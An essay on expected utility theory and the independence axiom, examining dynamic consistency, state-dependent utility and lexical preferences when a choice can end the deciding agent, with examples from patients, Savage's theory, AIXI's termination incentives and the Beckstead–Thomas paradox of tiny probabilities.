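# Dynamic Consistency and the Independence Axiom When a Choice Can End the Agent

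## Lotteries, decision trees and the independence axiom

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The theory rests on a few axioms about preference, and the independence axiom is the most disputed of them. A leading defence of that axiom is that agents who violate it make plans that they later abandon. This defence assumes that the agent will still exist when the time comes to carry out its plan, but some decisions carry a risk that it will not.

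A patient faces an operation that she has a 2/3 chance of surviving. If she survives, she will choose between two drugs. The first gives her ten more years for certain. The second gives her a 1/2 chance of thirty more years and a 1/2 chance of dying at once. Before the operation, she plans to take the second drug. She reasons that nothing is certain anyway, so she would rather have a 1/3 chance of thirty years than a 2/3 chance of ten. But once she has survived the operation and can have ten years for certain, she no longer wants to gamble.

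Should she stick to the plan? She has learned only that she survived the operation, which is the case the plan was made for, and she knows nothing new about either drug. But she made the plan when she still had a 1/3 chance of dying during the operation, and that danger has passed.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A final outcome is a description of everything the agent cares about, including its own past and what happens after it ends. If the patient cares how she dies, or what becomes of her children afterwards, those facts belong in the description. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Her plan to gamble, for instance, is a lottery with a 1/3 chance of thirty years and a 2/3 chance of death.

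Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. To mix X with Z in proportion p is to form a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z with probability 1 − p. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used mixtures of this kind in 1944 to derive expected utility from conditions on preference. In their now usual form there are four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
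- Transitivity: an agent who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, finds X at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.
- Independence: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers X mixed with Z to Y mixed with Z in the same proportion.

Preferences about death can violate continuity. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but who will not accept any chance of sudden death for the sake of the second bar. Continuity requires this person to prefer some mixture of two bars and death to one bar for certain.

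The patient's preferences violate independence. Let X be ten years for certain, Y the gamble with a 1/2 chance of thirty years, and Z death. Once she is awake, she prefers X to Y. Now mix each with a 1/3 chance of Z. The first mixture gives a 2/3 chance of ten years, and the second gives a 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 chance of thirty years. On the eve of the operation, she preferred the second mixture. Independence does not allow her preference to reverse when the same chance of the same outcome is added to both options.

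The pattern is familiar and does not depend on death. In Gustafsson's version, a person prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Many people find both preferences sensible. They see no reason to risk ending up with nothing when one option is certain, but when both options are risky, the bigger prize looks worth the extra risk.

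Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to numbers. Take a finite set of final outcomes. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each final outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

where lottery L yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, and so on. It is easy to see why an agent who ranks lotteries this way satisfies independence. When we subtract the expected utility of one mixture from that of the other, Z cancels, and what remains is p × (EU(X) − EU(Y)). For positive p this has the same sign as EU(X) − EU(Y).

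No utilities fit the patient's preferences. If death has a utility of 0, ten years a utility of 1 and thirty years a utility of v, her preference for the safe drug after the operation requires 1 > v/2, so v < 2. But her preference for the gamble beforehand requires v/3 > 2/3, so v > 2.

The 0 for death in that calculation is an arbitrary point on a scale, like 0 degrees Celsius, and does not measure how bad death is. The function u is unique only up to a positive linear transformation, so we can multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same number to each, without changing the ranking of lotteries. The agent's preferences do determine how large the utility gap between death and ten years is, compared with the gap between ten years and thirty.

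### Decision trees and backward induction

The four axioms concern a single choice that the agent makes before any uncertainty resolves. Etchart (2002) contrasts this static setting with dynamic choice, in which the agent makes some decisions after part of the uncertainty has resolved. Decision theorists draw dynamic choices as trees. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, and a random event determines the branch at each chance node. The branches end at terminal nodes, which represent final outcomes.

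The standard way to solve a tree is backward induction: the agent first predicts what it would choose at the last choice nodes, then chooses at earlier nodes in the light of those predictions. A tree from Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, shows the method at work. An urn holds 90 balls. Suppose that 40 are amber, 20 blue and 30 green, and that the agent cares only about expected money. Someone will draw one ball. At the first choice node the agent has two options:

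- A safe option, which pays $50 if the ball is amber or blue.
- A contingent bet. The agent first learns whether the ball is green. If it is not, the agent reaches a second choice node and stakes a $100 prize on either amber or blue.

If the ball is green, the agent receives the same sum x under both options, and the problem ends there.

The agent reaches the second choice node only if the ball is not green, which leaves 60 balls, 40 of them amber. At that node, a bet on amber is worth 40/60 × $100, or about $67, and a bet on blue is worth about $33, so the agent would bet on amber. Predicting this at the first node, the agent values the contingent bet at 60/90 × $67, or about $44, plus a 30/90 chance of x. The safe option is worth 60/90 × $50, or about $33, plus the same chance of x, so the agent takes the contingent bet.

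The sum x made no difference at either node, and an agent who wrote out a full plan at the start would have chosen "contingent bet, then amber", the same plan reached by backward induction. For agents who satisfy independence, both the irrelevance of x and this agreement follow from the axiom.

### Dynamic consistency, separability and reduction

An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later node it reaches, it still prefers the plan it preferred at the start. The patient is not dynamically consistent. The condition applies only at nodes the agent reaches, and a patient who dies during surgery reaches no second node at which she could change her mind.

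Separability requires that preferences at a node not depend on branches that can no longer occur. *Are bygones bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2005) states it as a principle that behaviour should be independent of history and of eventualities the agent can no longer reach. An agent with separable preferences at the second node of the urn tree does not care what green would have paid. Many economists call this condition "consequentialism", which is confusing because Peter Hammond used the same word for a different and larger set of assumptions.

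Reduction requires the agent to value a lottery resolved in stages by the overall probabilities of its final outcomes. The patient relied on it when she treated a 2/3 chance of surviving, followed by a 1/2 chance of thirty years, as a 1/3 chance of thirty years.

Together these three conditions lead to independence. The first two require the agent's ranking of plans at the start to agree with its ranking of what remains later, whatever lies on the other branch. Reduction then turns those plans into mixtures. *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (Sarin and Wakker, 1994) credits Edi Karni and David Schmeidler with the formal result that the three conditions hold together only under expected utility.

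An agent who violates independence must therefore give up at least one of the three. Siniscalchi shows how this can happen in a second tree, based on an example by the economist Maurice Allais. The urn now holds 100 numbered balls. If a ball from 12 to 100 is drawn, the problem ends and the agent receives a prize x. If a ball from 1 to 11 is drawn, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a bet that pays $5 million on balls 2 to 11 and nothing on ball 1.

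Siniscalchi's agent gives probabilities a non-standard weight. It squares the probability of getting at least a given prize, and multiplies the result by the utility which that prize adds to the next one down. Suppose that its utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. Here is what it prefers when x is $1 million:

| When the agent evaluates | Certain $1 million | Risky bet | Preferred |
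|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 | Certain $1 million |
| At the second choice node | 1 | (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 | Risky bet |

The agent violates dynamic consistency because it plans to take the certain million but wants the bet once it reaches the second node. It still satisfies reduction, since it multiplied the probabilities through, and separability, since it ignored x at that node.

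If x is changed to nothing, the certain option scores 0.11² = 0.0121 at the start and the bet scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent plans to bet. It still wants to bet at the second node, so its plan and its later choice no longer conflict. Yet the only change was to the prize on a branch that has already been ruled out by the time the agent makes its second choice. This raises the question of whether death on such a branch could make the same kind of difference.

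### Three ways to handle a change of mind

Suppose the patient can also ask the surgeon, before the operation, to give her the gamble drug while she is still unconscious. If she survives, getting the drug this way will give her a week of nausea. Her choice depends on how she deals with the preferences she will have when she wakes up.

A naive chooser ignores that her preferences will change. The plan she likes best is to wake up and take the gamble, without the nausea, so she declines the surgeon's offer. Then she wakes up and takes the safe drug, so she has carried out a plan that she initially ranked below the gamble.

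A sophisticated chooser predicts the change and plans around it. She knows that if she wakes up with a choice, she will choose the safe drug, so she rules out the plan to wake up and gamble. She can still choose between the safe drug and the gamble with nausea. If she prefers the gamble even with a week of nausea, she accepts the offer. This is backward induction again, applied to an agent who disagrees with her later self.

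A resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it. She declines the offer and, after waking up, takes the gamble as planned. Judged by the patient's preferences on the eve of the operation, she does best of the three choosers.

It is hard to say what the resolute patient is thinking when she takes the second drug. If she prefers the safe drug, all things considered, but takes the other one, she chooses against her own preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) raises the worry that this makes little sense of preference. If she cares about keeping to her plans, the description of the final outcomes should include that concern, and her preferences should already reflect it. She might instead revise her preferences when she adopts the plan. Gustafsson replies that an agent who has to adopt new preferences to avoid trouble has not vindicated the old ones.

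The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen give up separability instead. Sarin and Wakker describe this proposal as allowing the value of what remains at one node to depend on what lay on the other branch. On this view, when the patient wakes up and weighs the two drugs, she can still count the death she risked, and so can still prefer the gamble. She keeps to her plan without going against any preference she has at the time. But we have to accept that a death that did not happen bears on which drug she should take.

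### Two effects of termination

Termination is the end of the deciding agent, after which it makes no choices. This means death for a person and shutdown for an artificial agent. Termination affects a decision problem in two separate ways, and arguments about it go wrong when they confuse the two.

First, it changes the value of the outcome. Death is usually much worse than the alternatives, and the utility function u includes this difference.

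Second, it removes all later choices, which changes the shape of the tree. The patient can die on the operating table or from the gamble drug. If she regards these deaths as equally bad, they have the same utility, but only death on the table deprives her of a choice between drugs. By the time the gamble drug kills her, she has already made that choice.

Either effect can occur without the other. A losing lottery ticket changes what the agent gets but doesn't remove its later choices. Decision theorists often use the example of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast before his ship passes the sirens, because their song would make him want to stay with them forever. The ropes take away his next choice, but he is still alive and on his way home to Ithaca.

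A terminal node also doesn't imply that the agent has ceased to exist. If the ball is green, the agent collects x and goes on to make many more choices that the tree leaves out. The utility of collecting x has to include the value of those choices to the agent. If the agent dies, there are no further choices to count, so the utility of the final outcome has to come entirely from the life already lived and from whatever the agent cares about in the world after its death.

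## What utility to give an outcome in which the agent ends

Death can have a utility even though a dead patient has no preferences and enjoys nothing, because the function u summarises how the patient ranks lotteries on the eve of the operation, when she is alive and has preferences about dying. It does not measure how an outcome feels when it happens.

The agent is also ranking whole histories. If she is a person, every history ends in death, including one in which she lives thirty more years, so "the utility of death" is shorthand for the utility of a life that ends now, compared with lives that end later.

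Suppose another patient satisfies all four axioms. Her doctor asks her to compare ten more years for certain with a gamble that gives her thirty years with probability p and immediate death otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.6, then ten years has utility 0.6 on a scale where immediate death is 0 and thirty years is 1. She can answer only while she is alive, but she also has to make the choice while she is alive.

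Death does not have to be the lowest-ranked outcome either. The epigraph of *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) is David Hume's remark that age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than annihilation. Someone who agrees with Hume ranks some longer histories below shorter ones.

### Where the zero point matters

Adding the same number to the utility of every history changes no choice. But when a history's utility is the sum of the rewards for each period the agent exists, the zero point of those rewards matters.

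Take an agent that can either run for ten periods, with a reward of 1 in each, or end at once with a total of 0. Here are two ways to move its zero point:

| Change | Ten periods | Immediate termination | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | Ten periods |
| Subtract 20 from each history | −10 | −20 | Ten periods |
| Subtract 2 from each period's reward | −10 | 0 | Immediate termination |

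If a history lasts T periods, adding c to every reward adds cT to its total. This doesn't change the ranking of histories that are equally long. When their lengths differ, a positive c raises the totals of longer histories relative to shorter ones, and a negative c lowers them. The expected total of a lottery changes by c times the expected number of periods.

The agent maximises expected utility before and after the change, so it satisfies independence both times, but its preferences are different. A reward of 0 means that a period is exactly as good as no period at all. The zero point for rewards is therefore a substantial claim about what the agent wants, whereas the zero point for whole histories is arbitrary.

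One repair is to assign 0 to each of the ten periods in which the agent no longer exists, then subtract 2 from those periods too. Immediate termination now scores −20 against −10, which restores the original ranking. But this repair still requires someone to decide how a period of non-existence compares with the others.

### Death as missing probability

Martin and colleagues found this problem in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI can learn any environment that a computer program could generate, although no computer could run AIXI itself. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, together called a percept.

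AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. It averages the predictions of a huge class of programs, some of which stop making predictions at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a)

where h is the history so far, a is the action just taken, and the sum runs over all possible percepts e. If no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again, because its policy only maps histories that end in a percept to actions. So death in this model is termination.

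This event in effect has a reward of 0, although no one chose that value. The agent values a policy by multiplying each reward by the probability of receiving it and adding up the results, with later rewards discounted, so a percept that never arrives adds nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value as it would if the missing probability were assigned to a death state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0.

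Whether 0 is a good or bad value for death depends on the other rewards. If they lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome for the agent, and if they lie between −1 and 0, it is the best. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, this agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it has one.

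Those two theorems concern certain death, but a shift in rewards also changes how much risk an agent will accept. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example where this is easy to calculate. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action, with a reward of 1, and a risky action, with a reward of 2 but a 1/2 chance of termination before the reward arrives. The agent multiplies a reward at step t by 1/2ᵗ.

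Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking the risky action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, since the agent's chance of still existing also halves at each step, so the safe policy is better. If 1 is subtracted from both rewards, the safe policy is worth 0 and the risky policy 1/3, so the risky policy is better, even though neither reward is negative and the difference between them is still 1.

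Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the reward range as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, and no one would have to specify a shutdown condition. They concede that a suicidal agent is dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a hard design problem. They also warn that computable agents may behave differently from the ideal agents in their theorems.

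Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the probability of death. A program that stops making predictions may be a bad model of an environment that continues. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst continuation.

If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is 0 forever, and the agent behaves as if it expected death. In the example above, though, the lowest reward is 1, so an agent that assumes the worst expects at least 1 at every step after the predictions stop. This raises the value of the risky policy from 2/3 to 4/3. The safe policy is still worth 1, so the agent takes the risk.

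Under the death interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter let the designer assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one. This removes the implicit 0, since the designer must specify how good it is for a history to stop at each point.

### Learning the chance of death by surviving

How much a possible death counts in a decision depends on its probability as well as its utility. The agent may have to learn that probability from experience, but it can only have experience of surviving.

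Suppose an agent starts with even odds between two hypotheses that differ only in whether each step carries a 10% risk of death or no risk. If it survives twenty steps, its probability for the risky hypothesis falls from 50% to about 11%, because the chance of surviving that long under that hypothesis is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero along the history it actually experiences, even when the environment is risky at every step.

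The updating is sound, although Martin and colleagues call the result counterintuitive. If many such agents started, half in each environment, only about one in nine of those still running after twenty steps would be in the risky one. But an agent in the risky environment can never observe the event that would correct its belief. AIXI can also remain convinced that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. In Martin and colleagues' summary, AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

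### Money that arrives after death

The probabilities in a lottery are given. In his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage wanted to derive an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy his postulates maximises expected utility.

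He infers the probabilities from bets. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it snows presumably thinks rain more likely. This inference works only if $100 is worth the same to her in the rain as in the snow. When the value of a prize depends on the state in which she receives it, economists call her utility state-dependent. Death is an obvious case, because money is usually worth less to her if she is dead, except for what she wants to leave her heirs.

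The best-known counterexample to Savage comes from private letters that the economist Jacques Drèze later published. Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, sketched the case of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation, and Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works it out in four versions. The husband, Mr. Smith, can bet on whether his wife survives. If she lives, $x has a utility of x to him. If she dies, its utility depends on how he reacts:

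| Mr. Smith if his wife dies | Utility of $x | Conclusion from his bets |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious | √x | Which event he thinks likelier depends on the stakes |
| Ascetic | −x | An impossible event is likelier than her death |
| Devastated | The same for every x | Her death has probability 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | Her death is less likely than he really believes |

The cautious and ascetic husbands each violate one of Savage's postulates, so an observer can tell that something is wrong, but the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of them. Suppose the downhearted husband thinks his wife has a 1/2 chance of surviving. A $100 bet on her survival is worth 1/2 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same bet on her death is worth 1/2 × 50 = 25. Savage's method assumes that $100 is worth the same to him in both cases, so an observer using it would conclude that he thinks she has a 2/3 chance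 of surviving.

The chooser's own death works in the same way. A person who doesn't care what happens to her money after she dies has no reason to bet on dying, however likely she thinks it is, so her bets look exactly like those of someone who is certain she will live.

Baccelli argues that state-dependent utility requires no more agreement with a future self, such as the man Mr. Smith would become after his wife's death, than ordinary utility does. When the chooser herself may die, she has no later self to agree with in the outcome where she dies, so only her present ranking matters.

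### Savage's reply and the constant acts

Savage replied that Aumann had misdescribed the consequences. Mr. Smith receives either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", rather than just $50, and these can have different utilities. This is the right way to describe a final outcome, but it causes trouble in the rest of Savage's theory.

The trouble comes from what Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call the constant-act assumption, that for every consequence there is an act that has that consequence in all states. They illustrate it with Savage's example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. One possible consequence is a good six-egg omelet, so the assumption requires an act that produces this omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten.

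When one of the outcomes is death, the required acts are contradictory. One would have to yield "$50 and the operation has failed" in states where the operation succeeds. If the chooser is the patient, another would have to leave her dead in states where she survives. She cannot perform such an act, and it is hard to see what preferring it would mean.

Gaifman and Liu show that Savage needed far fewer constant acts than he assumed. For problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences, two are enough, provided one is better than the other. Savage's method first uses them to derive probabilities. To find the utility of an act that ranks between them, we look for an event E that makes the agent indifferent between that act and a bet that gives the better consequence if E occurs and the worse one otherwise. The act's utility is the probability of E.

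This removes the impossible omelets, but it doesn't solve Aumann's problem. The probabilities still come from bets that use the two chosen prizes. If the difference between those prizes matters less to the agent when someone has died, the bets will understate the probability of that death, just as they did for the downhearted husband.

### Why choices fix only the product

The difficulty is easiest to see in the formula for the value of an act f:

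V(f) = π(s₁) × u₁(f(s₁)) + π(s₂) × u₂(f(s₂)) + …

where π(s₁) is the probability of state s₁ and u₁ is the agent's utility function in that state. Halve the probability of a state and double every utility in it, and the product is the same. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, but dividing all of them by their sum fixes that without changing the ranking of acts.

Suppose a woman gives herself a 10% chance of dying this year, and a dollar left to her heirs is worth half as much to her as a dollar she can spend. When she bets, she gives a weight of 0.9 to money paid if she lives and 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 to money paid if she dies. Someone who valued both dollars equally and put the chance of death at 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, would make the same bets.

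We also can't learn from her bets how bad she thinks it is to die. If we subtract a million from every utility in the state where she dies, the expected utility of each act falls by one million times her probability of death. She can't influence that probability, so every act loses the same amount and the ranking of acts doesn't change. Her bets are therefore evidence only of how much she values money left to her heirs, which is a separate question from how much she minds dying.

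Drèze studied choices that change the probabilities. If the woman can pay for a better surgeon, the utility she gives death no longer cancels out, because paying makes death less likely. Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, survey both kinds of problem, treating life insurance as a case in which the agent doesn't influence the risk and the demand for safety as one in which the agent does. Choices that affect risk reveal more about an agent, but Baccelli argues in a separate paper that in general they are still not enough to identify the agent's beliefs.

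Karni and Schmeidler ask the agent to rank ordinary bets and also lotteries with stated probabilities over outcomes such as "I die and my heirs receive $50". Because the probabilities are stated, her own beliefs about the operation don't affect how she ranks the lotteries, and an observer can infer her utilities from that ranking. If a dollar after death is worth half a dollar in life to her, the observer can divide the weight of 0.05 by 1/2 and recover her 10% chance of death.

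The objection to this method is that many of the comparisons are hypothetical. As Baccelli points out, the agent may have to compare two lotteries that give the same event different probabilities, even though she believes neither probability and no actual choice could give her either lottery. This is a serious problem for Savage's project of inferring beliefs from choices alone. It is less serious for the patient choosing between two drugs, because her doctors tell her each drug's risk and she can actually choose between them.

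State-dependent utility is not in itself a reason to reject independence. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalises Karni and Schmeidler's result, assumes that both sets of preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence. Once the final outcomes specify who is alive, independence applies to them as it does to any other outcomes.

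Giving up independence may not help explain puzzling choices about money after death. Karni's *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis of Risk Aversion with State-Dependent Preferences* extended Machina's alternative to expected utility to such choices and applied it to insurance against dying in a plane crash. Karni found that when buying this insurance is inconsistent with expected utility theory, it also conflicts with Machina's hypothesis about attitudes to risk.

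## Treating death as infinitely bad, or as not counting at all

If death has a finite utility, however low, then a small enough risk of it is worth taking for any improvement. Some people reject this because they think no candy bar is worth any chance of dying. Others say that death is nothing to the person who dies and should be left out of the calculation. Neither group puts death on the same scale as everything else. Independence still holds if death is infinitely bad, but it can fail if the agent ignores the outcomes in which she dies.

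### Survival first, everything else second

An agent who thinks death is infinitely bad can rank lotteries by her probability of survival, and use the expected utility of everything else she cares about only to break ties. This is called a lexical ordering because dictionaries sort words in a similar way, by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match.

Nakamura credits Hausner (1954) with first extending von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to orderings of this kind. Blume et al. describe the general form in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*. Each gamble has a list of expected utilities, and the better gamble is the one with the higher utility at the first place where the two lists differ.

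Gustafsson's person with the candy bars fits this pattern. If each bar is worth 1, one bar with no risk scores (1, 1). Two bars with a one-in-a-million risk of death score roughly (0.999999, 2), which is worse because the survival score is lower. The same is true of any smaller risk above zero, so continuity fails. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) states the refusal as the condition that no lottery between a slight improvement and the worst outcome is at least as good as what the agent already has.

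Independence holds. When we mix X and Y with the same Z, Z cancels from both scores, as it does in ordinary expected utility. The same score that ranks X and Y therefore ranks the mixtures, and in the same order.

Dynamic consistency holds for the same reason. When an agent may reach a later choice node, the other branches add the same amount to the score of every plan she could make for that node, so the plan she ranked highest at the start still ranks highest when she gets there. If the patient from the earlier example ranked survival first, she would plan to take the safe drug, because it gives her a 2/3 chance of surviving both the operation and the drug, compared with 1/3 for the gamble. After the operation, the chances are 1 and 1/2, so she still takes the safe drug.

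So an agent does not need continuity to keep to her plans. In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove that lexical scores of this kind, possibly with infinitely many entries, can represent any transitive preferences that satisfy a strong form of independence, even if those preferences violate both continuity and completeness.

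### The cost of never trading survival

People accept small risks of death every day. In *Summary*, a digest of a philosophy paper on tiny probabilities, Francis gives the example of walking to the shops when a car might kill you on the way. He thinks it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper. A lexical agent would stay at home even if that reduced its chance of dying by only one in a trillion.

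Her second score matters only when two options carry exactly the same risk of death, and real options almost never do. In practice, she would spend her life minimising that risk and do little else for its own sake.

This is evidence that few people have lexical preferences, although it doesn't prove that such preferences are irrational. Many who say that no candy bar is worth any risk of death may be picturing too large a risk. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* reports that a typical reply to this intuition is to consider a much smaller risk, such as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

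The lexical agent also has to decide what counts as surviving, since everyone dies eventually. If it means living for another year, a woman who will die in thirteen months without an operation must refuse one that has a 1% risk of killing her now and would otherwise give her thirty years. If it means living for another thirty years, someone certain to live another twenty-nine years must give them up for a 1% chance of thirty years and a 99% chance of dying today. The rule was supposed to make the agent cautious about death, but here it makes her reckless because it counts living twenty-nine more years as a failure to survive.

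She could avoid this by treating only immediate death as infinitely bad. But immediate death differs from death tomorrow by a single day, and independence makes it hard to treat one as infinitely worse than the other.

The philosopher Larry Temkin raised a similar problem with a sequence of annual incomes that starts above $1 million and falls one dollar at a time to zero. A large enough chance of gaining a dollar always seems to make up for a small risk of losing one. It also seems that someone well off should not accept any risk of losing everything for one extra dollar. These judgements conflict if independence and transitivity hold.

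Days of life can take the place of dollars. Suppose a woman expects to live thirty years, or 10,950 days, and is indifferent between this and an even chance of one day more or one day less. Suppose she has the same attitude at every shorter length. Call the original length B, one day more A, one day less C and two days less D. Then:

- B is as good as a 1/2 chance of A and a 1/2 chance of C.
- C is as good as a 1/2 chance of B and a 1/2 chance of D.
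- Replacing C in the first line, B is as good as a 1/2 chance of A, a 1/4 chance of B and a 1/4 chance of D.
- Independence lets us remove the 1/4 chance of B, so B is as good as a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of D.

She now accepts a risk of losing two days to gain one. If we continue this way until no days are left, she is indifferent between thirty years for certain and a gamble that carries a 1 in 10,951 risk of immediate death and otherwise gives her one more day.

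The even odds only make the arithmetic easy. If she accepts some trade at every step, she will accept some risk of immediate death for one extra day. To keep treating death as infinitely bad, she has to name a step at which no chance of a longer life makes up for any risk of a slightly shorter one. She can say that the last day is different because without it she has no future at all, but then she must be willing to give up any number of later years for even a slight reduction in the risk of losing that day.

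### Paying to remove a tiny risk

Gustafsson uses an argument he describes as almost a money pump to try to show that violating continuity is irrational. A money pump is a series of choices in which an agent pays for something she could have had for free.

Suppose a woman holds a lottery that gives her two candy bars with a probability just below 1 and kills her otherwise. Someone offers to remove the risk for a fixed fee. She pays, and she would pay the same fee if the risk were a thousand or a billion times smaller. As the risk shrinks, it becomes almost certain that she would have survived without paying.

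But she is never quite certain to lose. Gustafsson therefore needs a stronger principle than the one behind ordinary money pumps, one that prohibits paying a fixed amount when one is arbitrarily likely to get nothing in return. He grants that this principle may be less plausible. He also mentions the rule Stochastic Leximin, which compares lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome on which those chances differ. Given complete and transitive preferences over final outcomes, this rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. It violates continuity, but no one can pump an agent who follows it into a sure loss.

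The argument is unlikely to move someone who thinks death is infinitely bad. For her, a tiny reduction in the risk of death is worth more than any fee. Gustafsson concedes that infinite differences in preference may justify such behaviour, but says his argument is compelling if the agent has none. The argument therefore works best against people who want to refuse every risk of death but don't think death is infinitely bad.

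### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a case in which refusing small risks looks foolish, but accepting them looks worse. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. You accept. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

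After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years. It works with probability 0.999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10²¹, so you almost certainly die that night.

Each trade looked like an improvement, but the whole series was a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Timidity: for some prize, no increase in its size, however large, makes up for some tiny drop in its probability.
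- Recklessness: for any certain prize and any tiny probability, some finite prize is so large that this tiny chance of it is better than the certain one.
- Non-transitivity: some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The lexical agent is timid. She refuses the first trade because it lowers her chance of surviving the night from 1 to 0.999, and she would refuse it even if the ticket were for a billion years. Her preferences violate continuity but satisfy independence and transitivity.

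A less drastic way to be timid keeps all four axioms. Suppose the utility of living y more years is y/(y + 100), which rises with y but never reaches 1, and death has a utility of 0. The agent multiplies each ticket's utility by its probability:

| Trades made | Years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9861 |
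| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9939 |

She stops after five trades, with a 99.5% chance of living 100,000 years. A longer life could add at most 0.001 to her utility, too little to justify another 0.1% cut in her chances.

An agent whose utility has no upper limit is reckless. If her utility equals years of life, each trade multiplies her expected utility by 9.99, so she makes all 50,000. She too satisfies independence, and she never regrets her plan to keep trading, since at each step she still prefers the next ticket. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite prize, however small, above every guaranteed finite one.

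Giving up independence doesn't necessarily help. Siniscalchi's agent, who squared probabilities, would multiply the value of her ticket by 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98, at each trade, so she would also make all 50,000 trades. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about risk-weighted expected utility, which lets agents give extra weight to bad outcomes. If utility has no upper limit, a large enough prize can outweigh any fixed reduction in the weight of its probability.

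One could also ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas point out that simple versions fail because every outcome is improbable if described finely enough. They formulate a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst extremes of a lottery except to break ties. With the cut-off at 1%, an agent who values each year equally makes about 4,600 trades before she stops. By then she has roughly a 99% chance of dying that night, so tail discounting has hardly protected her.

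Someone could instead agree that every trade is an improvement and still hold that the original ticket is better than the last one. This view denies transitivity. It fits most people's reactions to the story, but it provides no obvious point at which to stop trading.

The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to the paradox by suggesting that it isn't irrational to set formal decision theory aside when it leads to bad results. According to its title, the tool breaks "when values are huge". But the first few tickets are for ten, a hundred and a thousand years, and someone who gives up the theory still has to decide which to accept.

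For a person's own survival, the limit on utility seems the least objectionable of these answers. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical even here, but they find a limit less plausible for other goods, such as the number of lives saved. They note that if the value of good lives has an upper limit, then helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could be almost worthless because a lot of great things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. Independence allows this, because it only requires the agent to ignore an outcome that both options share with the same probability, and the distant lives belong to the same outcome as the people she helps. The objection has less force against a limit on the value of a person's own years, because she is present for all of them.

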